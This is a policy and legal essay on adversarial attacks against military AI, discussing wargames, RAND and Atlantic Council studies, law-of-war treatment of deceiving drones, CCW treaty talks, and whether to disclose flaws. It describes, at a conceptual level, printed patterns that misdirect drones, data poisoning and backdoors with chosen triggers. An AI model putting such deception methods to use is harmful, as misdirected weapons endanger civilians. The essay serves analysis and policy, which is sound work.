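In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested a related danger in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

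The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had such an attack against them. A third group was in both situations, and a fourth was in neither. The attack could become unavailable at any time.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only the attack used them, as did 11% of teams with both the attack and the vulnerability. No team without the attack did. Teams with the attack were also more likely to put nuclear forces on alert. The researchers blame overconfidence, which encouraged players to target the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means as well.

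The gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams. The cyberattack was also deliberately more powerful than any a state is likely to have, and an attack on drones would offer far less. Every team that had the attack was uncertain how long it would last, so the game can't show whether its short life made players more aggressive. But the game does suggest that a secret advantage can be dangerous because of how it affects its owner's judgement.

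### What RAND Europe and the Atlantic Council found

RAND's European branch published *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a study for the British Foreign Office, on 29 September 2026. The study uses five scenarios to illustrate how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability.

The study found that governments may struggle to tell whether a fragile model has malfunctioned or been attacked, and that an attacker could hit nuclear command by accident because command systems are shared. Armed groups and other non-state attackers make it harder to identify who is responsible. The study also warns that if allies and adversaries believe Britain's AI is vulnerable, its defences lose credibility, so a suspected flaw could do harm before anyone exploits it.

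Its broadest finding is that such attacks may favour the offence. This is more convincing for attacks on air defences and command networks than for attacks on the drones that accompany an invasion, because an invader can prepare attacks on defences and networks in advance and choose when to launch them.

RAND recommends that governments treat these attacks as a threat to strategic stability, not only as a technical problem. It says they should make military AI more robust, prepare fallback systems, share information about incidents with allies, and review serious incidents. It also calls for expertise beyond specialist technical teams, discussion in international forums, and red lines and communication channels with rivals.

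The Bayes example shows why two of these measures could be especially useful. Reviews help a government learn how often its systems fail without an attack, which it needs to know to judge whether an attack caused the next failure. A working fallback lets commanders keep operating while they determine who caused the failure.

For its March 2026 report, the Atlantic Council brought policy and academic experts to a closed workshop in Washington and described to them a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. The participants then ranked seven possible responses by how likely each seemed to escalate the conflict.

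| Response | Participants' view |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy and electronic warfare | Preferred first responses, often used together |
| Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves | Next choices |
| Economic sanctions | Useful in the medium term, too slow for an immediate response |
| A nuclear explosion designed to burn out electronics | Least likely and most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

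The participants thought that escalation depended on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not the attack used AI. They considered the presence of an adversary's troops nearby more escalatory than a swarm of AI-enabled drones. On this view, deceiving a drone into landing in an empty field would be mild compared with deceiving it into hitting a barracks. Even so, the council thinks AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

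Neither study can establish how likely any of these outcomes is. A scenario's author decides what happens in it, so even five plausible paths to escalation would not show that escalation is common. Workshop participants do not have to answer for soldiers' deaths or act on a warning that may be false, and the choices of experts in Washington are a poor guide to what Russian leaders would do.

The Baltic ranking also depends on who attacked first. The drones were already attacking when participants chose electronic warfare, so jamming them was self-defence. The result is weak evidence of how a rival would react to having its drones jammed or deceived during a tense but peaceful standoff.

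### Whether doubt makes leaders cautious

The analyst Edward Geist argues for the opposite effect in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after being struck, which is why states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts fear that AI could combine data from enough sensors for a rival to find all of these missiles and destroy them in a first strike.

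Geist doubts it, for reasons Lin explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). Sensor data may be wrong or planted by an enemy, and the data alone cannot show which parts to ignore. Each new source also makes it harder to compute a single consistent picture, and in the worst case no computer could finish in time. The launchers' owner, who knows them better than the attacker does, can also add decoys and other countermeasures and test each one against a simulated attack.

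Decoys could greatly reduce an attacker's confidence. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 36%. If decoys lower the chance for each launcher to 80%, the chance of finding all 20 falls to about 1%. A leader who expects even one surviving launcher to destroy a city has a strong reason not to strike.

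Lin adds that the computational worst case may rarely occur on a real battlefield, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. This weakens the claim that no computer could solve the problem, but the attacker would still have to deal with the decoys.

Geist uses the term "fog-of-war machines" for systems that produce such confusion. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) describes them as combinations of AI-generated deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. A later RAND report that Geist co-wrote recommends investing more in AI tools for deception, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

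Whether doubt calms a crisis depends on what leaders doubt. Geist's argument is about an attacker who cannot be sure of finding every target. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a companion study on command and control (C2), warns that a government may have a reason to strike first if it doubts that its own forces could retaliate.

The wargame gives mixed evidence on that warning. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their nuclear weapons would work at all. No team's written plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason to use nuclear weapons.

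But many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or to automatic systems. One team authorised its commanders to launch if the neighbour successfully attacked the team's nuclear command, even without a nuclear attack. As Schneider and colleagues point out, these measures make accidental nuclear use more likely. A state that threatened a rival's command network might therefore make the rival more cautious at first but more dangerous later.

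Research on deceiving the drones and sensors that hunt for mobile missiles could make a first strike less attractive. Similar methods aimed at early-warning systems could have the opposite effect, because a rival might no longer be able to tell whether it was under attack.

### Whether the ability to disable each other's AI deters

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can deter each other by threatening sabotage, though they write about projects to build extremely powerful AI, not about autonomous weapons. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could hack the project or bomb its data centres. Expecting this, no state would try to build one. The proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

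To maintain this arrangement, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also list a fog-of-war machine as a possible superweapon, because it could hide a state's intentions. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents Geist's more optimistic view of such machines as an alternative to their argument.

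The idea is harder to apply to weapons. A huge data centre is a visible target, so a state can threaten to bomb it without revealing a secret. But if the state proves that it can deceive a particular drone, it may help the rival repair the flaw.

Mutual vulnerability deters attacks only when both sides can retaliate without the systems under attack. In nuclear deterrence, the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. If two states could disable each other's drones and each could respond after losing its own, neither would gain much by attacking first. But if the first attack also disabled the equipment needed to respond, each would have a reason to go first.

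### Possessing, revealing and using an attack

The effect on a crisis also depends on whether a state keeps an attack secret, tells the rival about it or uses it.

| What the state does | How it could calm a crisis | How it could make a crisis worse |
|---|---|---|
| Possesses an attack in secret | The rival has nothing to react to | The owner may become overconfident or rush to use it |
| Reveals that it has one | The rival may doubt its weapons and hold back | The rival may suspect sabotage, or hand more control to machines |
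| Uses it | It may stop a weapon without killing anyone | It may misdirect the weapon or disrupt nuclear command |

Revealing an attack makes the rival more likely to blame its own software bugs on the state that revealed it, even in a crisis where that state has done nothing. If the announcement raises the rival's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to 20%, the rival will treat a failure of its reliable drone as 91% likely to be sabotage instead of 68%.

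Leaders may pay less attention to such announcements than this implies. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from early 2023 in which experienced national security officials and experts faced a rival great power. The organisers varied how much players knew about the rival's use of AI, and different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. The games did not test how players would respond to learning of a flaw in their own AI, so they only partly answer the concern.

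Keeping an attack secret avoids the effect that announcing it would have on the rival, but it does not prevent overconfidence in the state that holds it, and the secrecy fails if the rival discovers the programme during a crisis. A state could reduce both risks by giving its leaders realistic estimates of how often the attack would fail and by leaving the attack out of plans that depend on striking first. An attack is safest when it is used against a weapon that is already attacking, affects only that weapon, and leaves it somewhere harmless. Disabling shared satellites or command networks before any fighting starts is much more dangerous, even if the aim is only to stop a fleet of drones.

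## What the law allows and what limits a state could set

A state can limit some of the risks of attack research by obeying rules that already bind it. States agreed on rules for deception in war more than a century ago. None mentions adversarial examples or poisoned data, so lawyers have to work out how rules about deceiving soldiers apply to deceiving machines.

### Ruses and perfidy

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and false information. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by betraying their trust in legal protection. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then opening fire. Firing from behind a bush is not perfidy, because hiding there doesn't lead the enemy to believe the law protects the soldier from attack.

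Most ways of deceiving a drone are ruses by this test. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, notes that a manual on air and missile warfare lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals among the lawful ruses. Deceptions that change how a weapon's software labels a target are harder to judge. For example, a pattern might make the software classify a tank as an ambulance, and the tank's crew might use the error to kill enemy troops.

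Kwik leans towards the view that this is not perfidy, because the rule is about deceiving a human and a machine only executes its program. On another reading, the weapon extends its owner's will, so deceiving the weapon deceives the owner. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator cancels a strike because the screen shows an ambulance. It is also stronger if the attack's designers specifically wanted the label "ambulance" than if they wanted any label except "tank" and got "ambulance" by chance.

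Whichever reading is right, a state has a practical reason not to trick enemy software into labeling military targets as protected. If an army's drones keep missing tanks disguised as ambulances, the army may program them to disregard the ambulance label, and the drones will then hit real ambulances. Similarly, a pattern that makes software detect a crowd of civilians on the roof of a barracks would teach the enemy to ignore crowds. Kwik's first instinct is that using such a pattern is not human shielding, since nobody is in danger.

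### When deceiving a weapon counts as an attack

Engineers call almost any attempt to fool a model an attack, but in the law of war an attack is an act of violence against an adversary. Anyone who launches one must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Using a sticker to deceive an AI system or corrupting its dataset is not itself violent, so it is hard to tell whether either counts as an attack under the law of war. Lawyers faced the same problem with computer code, and many now judge a cyber operation by whether it foreseeably causes death, injury or damage. Kwik applies this approach to AI, so whether a deception counts as an attack depends on what the deceiver intends and can foresee.

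| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deceiver launching an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Hit its owner's forces | Yes, with all of an attacker's duties towards civilians nearby |
| Hit civilians | Yes, an unlawful one and possibly a war crime |
| Waste its shots on anything except the real target | Yes, if the deceiver can foresee injury or damage |
| Ignore the real target | Probably not, though some lawyers might count a serious loss of military capacity |
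| Make more mistakes of any kind | Depends on how far the deceiver can foresee the results |

The third row goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a set of rules that legal experts published in 2020. Under the manual's commentary, people who interfere with a weapon take on an attacker's duties if they choose its targets, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, those duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik objects that even a careful owner may not detect the deception in time. Nobody would then be able to protect the civilians, so the duties should pass to the deceiver.

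Timing affects what the deceiver can foresee. Someone who poisons training data may not know where the weapon will fly a month later, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack. A backdoor is most likely to count, because the person who plants it chooses when and where to trigger the weapon's mistake.

A military that deceives a rival's autonomous weapon without launching an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it has no duty to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The weapon's owner also remains responsible for monitoring it, stepping in when it becomes dangerous, and making it resistant to deception.

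No treaty or court has adopted Kwik's scheme. One drawback of the scheme is that a military that tests its deceptions takes on more legal duties than one that does not, because it will foresee more harm. The duty of constant care should stop a military from skipping tests to avoid these duties, but it is vague, so a state that took civilian protection seriously would have to require the tests itself.

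### The tank and the bus

A pattern that makes a weapon ignore a tank is close to ordinary camouflage. It makes the weapon less violent, and its users need to do little more to protect civilians than if they had hidden the tank under a net and branches.

A pattern that makes a weapon strike a bus can be lawful or criminal, depending on the circumstances. If soldiers put it on an empty, abandoned bus in a field, it is a lawful decoy. If they put it on a bus full of passengers so that the enemy will be blamed, they have attacked civilians. If they scatter patterns around a town to draw fire away from their column, they may not care what the weapon hits. Under Kwik's scheme, this is still an attack, and they must consider who is in the town. Under the *Oslo Manual*, they might only have breached the duty of constant care.

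The two cases can also merge. Suppose trials show that when a drone fails to recognise a disguised tank, it attacks another vehicle 30% of the time. In an empty desert the disguise is still camouflage, but on a busy road the tank's crew can foresee that the drone may hit a civilian. William Boothby, a British military lawyer whom Kwik discusses, would probably call this a parry, which turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. He would probably leave an attacker's duties with the drone's owner. Under Kwik's test of foreseeable harm, the crew would probably take on those duties too.

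Kwik's answer is better for civilians, because the crew can choose another road and the drone's owner may not know that anything is wrong. But it places a heavy demand on a crew that is trying to survive. The burden should fall mainly on the people who test and issue the disguise, because they can tell crews where not to use it.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The duty starts with study, so it can apply to laboratory research long before any unit receives equipment. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Ukraine told a meeting of experts in 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures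 while some members have none, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

A disguise that only hides a truck probably needs no more legal review than camouflage paint. Equipment that steers a rival's weapon to a new target is much closer to a means of warfare. Its reviewers need trial results that show what the weapon does after it is redirected. Hegseth's ten-day target for reviewing counter-drone weapons leaves hardly any time to run such trials, though reviewers could read results that already exist.

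Software updates make an approval outdated. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same group of experts, recommends a new review after any modification with a significant impact on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Britain preferred "material impact", a standard that weapons reviewers already know. Both versions address states that modify their own weapons.

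When an attack works by deceiving a rival's drones, the rival can change its outcome overnight. A pattern that made the drones turn back last month might make them attack the nearest car this month. Cyber weapons pose a similar problem, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on legal reviews of them to work out when AI tools that keep learning need a new review. It would be sensible to review an attack on a rival's drones again at any sign that the drones have begun to behave differently.

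### Where the treaty talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair telling a meeting that the group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement on 4 September 2026. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, require human judgement and control, and cover testing and accountability.

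A review conference in November had to decide what to do with them. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries tried to open negotiations but failed. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding treaty, and that the UN's disarmament chief said one was still possible.

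Most governments want more than this. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. In March, the American delegation had rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

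Two of the states with the most reason to study each other's autonomous weapons can therefore block a binding treaty in this forum. Other states could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions, but neither of those two states would have to join it.

### Whether any proposal covers countermeasures

Under one paragraph of the 2025 draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for training and "the development of countermeasures". States could keep only as many as they needed for those purposes and had to destroy them afterwards.

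The chair had taken the exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that critics at a January 2026 consultation called the exception a loophole. They objected that it would let states keep weapons that the law of war already forbids, and that the chair had left out the convention's reporting and transparency duties.

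Requiring states to report makes sense, but limiting how many weapons they may keep for research works badly for software. A state can destroy a hundred cluster bombs in front of inspectors, but a laboratory with one copy of a targeting model can quickly make a thousand more. An exception that let states keep banned weapons for research would also cover little attack research, because a state can study a rival's lawful weapons without one.

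At the experts' final session, Australia accepted the ban on the understanding that any later treaty would set out exceptions for countermeasures. The chair's next draft dropped the whole paragraph containing the ban. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted this, according to the United Nations transcript. After the experts had adopted their report, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to the United Nations, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report restricts legitimate research or obliges states to share source code or training data.

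The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants stricter rules on the weapons themselves. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. This would protect a bus that carried soldiers in the morning and civilians later that day, but not a bus that the software mistook for a tank. Neither proposal deals with people who cause such mistakes.

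Attack research could still help treaty negotiators by supplying evidence of weapons' flaws. The 2025 draft would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. If researchers showed that a cheap printed pattern sends a certain drone towards buses, its owner would struggle to argue that the drone met this standard. The owner could reply that enemies can deceive any weapon, but would still have to explain what it had done about a known flaw. But a state that hopes to exploit the flaw will not publish it, so negotiators can expect such evidence mainly from defensive and civilian research.

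Letting states keep secret stocks of banned weapons for study would weaken a treaty. A better exception would require states to declare how many they hold and why, remove the explosives and admit visitors. States would dislike making the declaration, because it would reveal which of a rival's weapons they had recovered intact.

### Limits a state could adopt alone or with rivals

With no treaty likely before 2028, any earlier limits on attack research will have to come from states themselves. Five are worth considering.

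| Limit | What it would prevent | What it would cost | Whether others could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference with nuclear command | A rival mistaking an attack on drones for the start of a nuclear strike | Satellites and networks that also serve conventional forces become off limits | Not in advance, though a rival may detect a breach |
| No redirecting weapons towards civilians | Soldiers protecting themselves at civilians' expense | Extra trials, and the loss of some deceptions in towns | Only after an incident, and often not fully |
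| Separate authority for research and use | Developers pushing an attack into use on the strength of their own figures | Some delay | The published rule, but not the practice |
| Controls on publication | Rivals and criminals copying a ready-made attack | Fewer outside checks and slower repairs | Barely, but rivals have little need to |
| Red lines and crisis channels | Retaliation for a malfunction | Some secrecy and freedom of action | Whether the other side answers, but not whether it is honest |

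The ban on interfering with nuclear command has precedents. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any interference with their missile-warning systems that might lead to nuclear war. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, they promised not to interfere with the satellites and other means each used to monitor compliance. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although neither government can check the other's software.

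An attacker may not know which systems are off limits. For example, a rival may not want to reveal which of its satellites carry missile warnings. A state could start on its own by ruling out attacks on early-warning radars, national command networks and any satellite that might carry nuclear traffic. It would not have to give up decoys or disguises, the attacks best supported by evidence.

The law already forbids deliberately steering a weapon at civilians. A state could go further by adopting Kwik's view of foreseeable harm as policy. It would then test how the weapon behaves after each deception and avoid using the dangerous deceptions in towns.

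Verification would be hard even after a bus was hit. Kwik expects the weapon's owner to hold the evidence, since the owner controls the weapon and its records. But if the weapon was a drone without a radio link, the other side may hold the wreckage. Each side would then have part of the evidence and a reason to withhold it. Outside investigators could establish more if both sides kept records and agreed in advance to share them.

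The laboratory that develops an attack should not decide when to use it or be the only source of figures on how often it works. A state can impose this limit on itself without giving up much. The Defense Science Board wanted a similar separation, with the official in charge of counter-autonomy independent of those who buy autonomous weapons. In a wargame by Schneider and colleagues, teams with a secret cyberattack became overconfident, which suggests why such separation matters. Outside approval can cause delay, but a state can reduce it by approving low-risk methods in advance, such as decoys set up far from houses, and sending only the risky ones to a senior official.

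A state could easily make publication controls too broad. Kwik describes how the Chinese company Tencent showed in 2019 that an altered image on a roadside screen could switch on the windscreen wipers of passing Teslas. Because Tencent published the result, other carmakers could check their vehicles for similar flaws. Publication also lets outsiders catch errors, such as crediting a computed pattern with an effect that an ordinary decal would have had. A reasonable rule would keep secret the measurements that make an attack work on a particular weapon, but allow publication of general methods and defences.

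The red lines and crisis channel that RAND Europe recommends would help only if a rival's denials were believable. In the earlier example of drones failing during a standoff, attacks caused 40 of 59 failures, or 68%. If the rival always denies responsibility when innocent and does so 90% of the time when guilty, its denials cover 19 failures it did not cause and 36 attacks. After a denial, the chance that an attack caused the failure is therefore still 65%. If a guilty rival denied only half its attacks and stayed silent about the rest, a denial would lower that chance to 51%.

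A channel is therefore most useful between governments that have used it honestly in small incidents. They could build that record in peacetime by reporting their own tests near borders and shipping lanes. Even a doubtful denial can give engineers time to examine any equipment they can recover.

### Keeping a flaw secret or having it fixed

None of these limits settles whether a government should disclose a flaw that its researchers find. For ordinary software, the United States decides this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, officials from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments weigh the value of exploiting a flaw against the danger of leaving it open. They should tell the maker in most cases and reconsider each year any flaws they keep secret. If only a rival's drones use the software, there is little reason to tell the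 maker, because doing so would help the rival repair its weapons.

The process works best when a maker who learns of a flaw can fix it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford, gives reasons to doubt that this is true of AI. Fixing a model may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal work, or be impossible. Developers may therefore knowingly leave flawed systems running and try to limit the damage. Other flaws are short-lived because some organisations retrain their models constantly. It may even be unclear what counts as a flaw, since people can confuse face recognition just by wearing sunglasses.

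A rough formula shows how this changes the choice. Let K be what a state expects to gain by exploiting the flaw and H what it would lose if someone exploited the same flaw against its own forces and citizens. Let r be the chance of that happening, and f the share of the loss that a fix would prevent. Keeping the flaw secret looks better than disclosing it when

K > r × f × H

In an invented case, K is $10 million, H is $100 million and r is 20%. If a fix would prevent 90% of the loss, disclosure saves $18 million on average, which is more than K, so disclosure is better. If retraining would stop only one version of the attack and prevent 30% of the loss, disclosure saves $6 million and secrecy looks better. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when a flaw is hard to fix. That is bad for everyone who relies on the model, but the government can still warn them to check it against a second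 sensor without explaining how the attack works.

The choice is hardest when both sides use the same commercial models or parts. Russia's V2U runs on an Nvidia computer, and Varella reports that American forces used Anthropic's commercial model Claude in the war on Iran. A flaw in a widely used product endangers civilians as well as soldiers, which raises H. Telling the maker about the flaw may also lead to a fix in the rival's copy, which would remove K.

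A government might try to avoid choosing between disclosing the flaw and keeping the attack by quietly fixing only its own military's copies. If the armed forces account for $40 million of the $100 million at risk, a fix that prevents 90% of their loss is worth $7.2 million, and the state keeps an attack worth $10 million. The total of $17.2 million is almost as much as the $18 million from disclosure, but civilians and allies remain exposed. The fix may also not stay secret, because once the rival captures an updated drone, its engineers can compare the new software with the old and work out what changed.

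Rivals may also have adapted the same model in different ways. Musser and colleagues warn that neither attacks nor fixes necessarily carry over between versions of a model, so telling the maker about a flaw may not fix the rival's copy.

Disclosing a flaw to the maker can protect one side sooner than the other. A company can update a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but a drone that works without a link carries its own copy, which has to be updated separately. The US Navy needed six months to update its mine-hunting drones, and a rival with a faster process would be protected first. A government can avoid giving a rival that advantage by preparing its military's update before it tells the maker. If civilians depend on the product, the delay should be short and have a fixed deadline, because they remain exposed while the military prepares.
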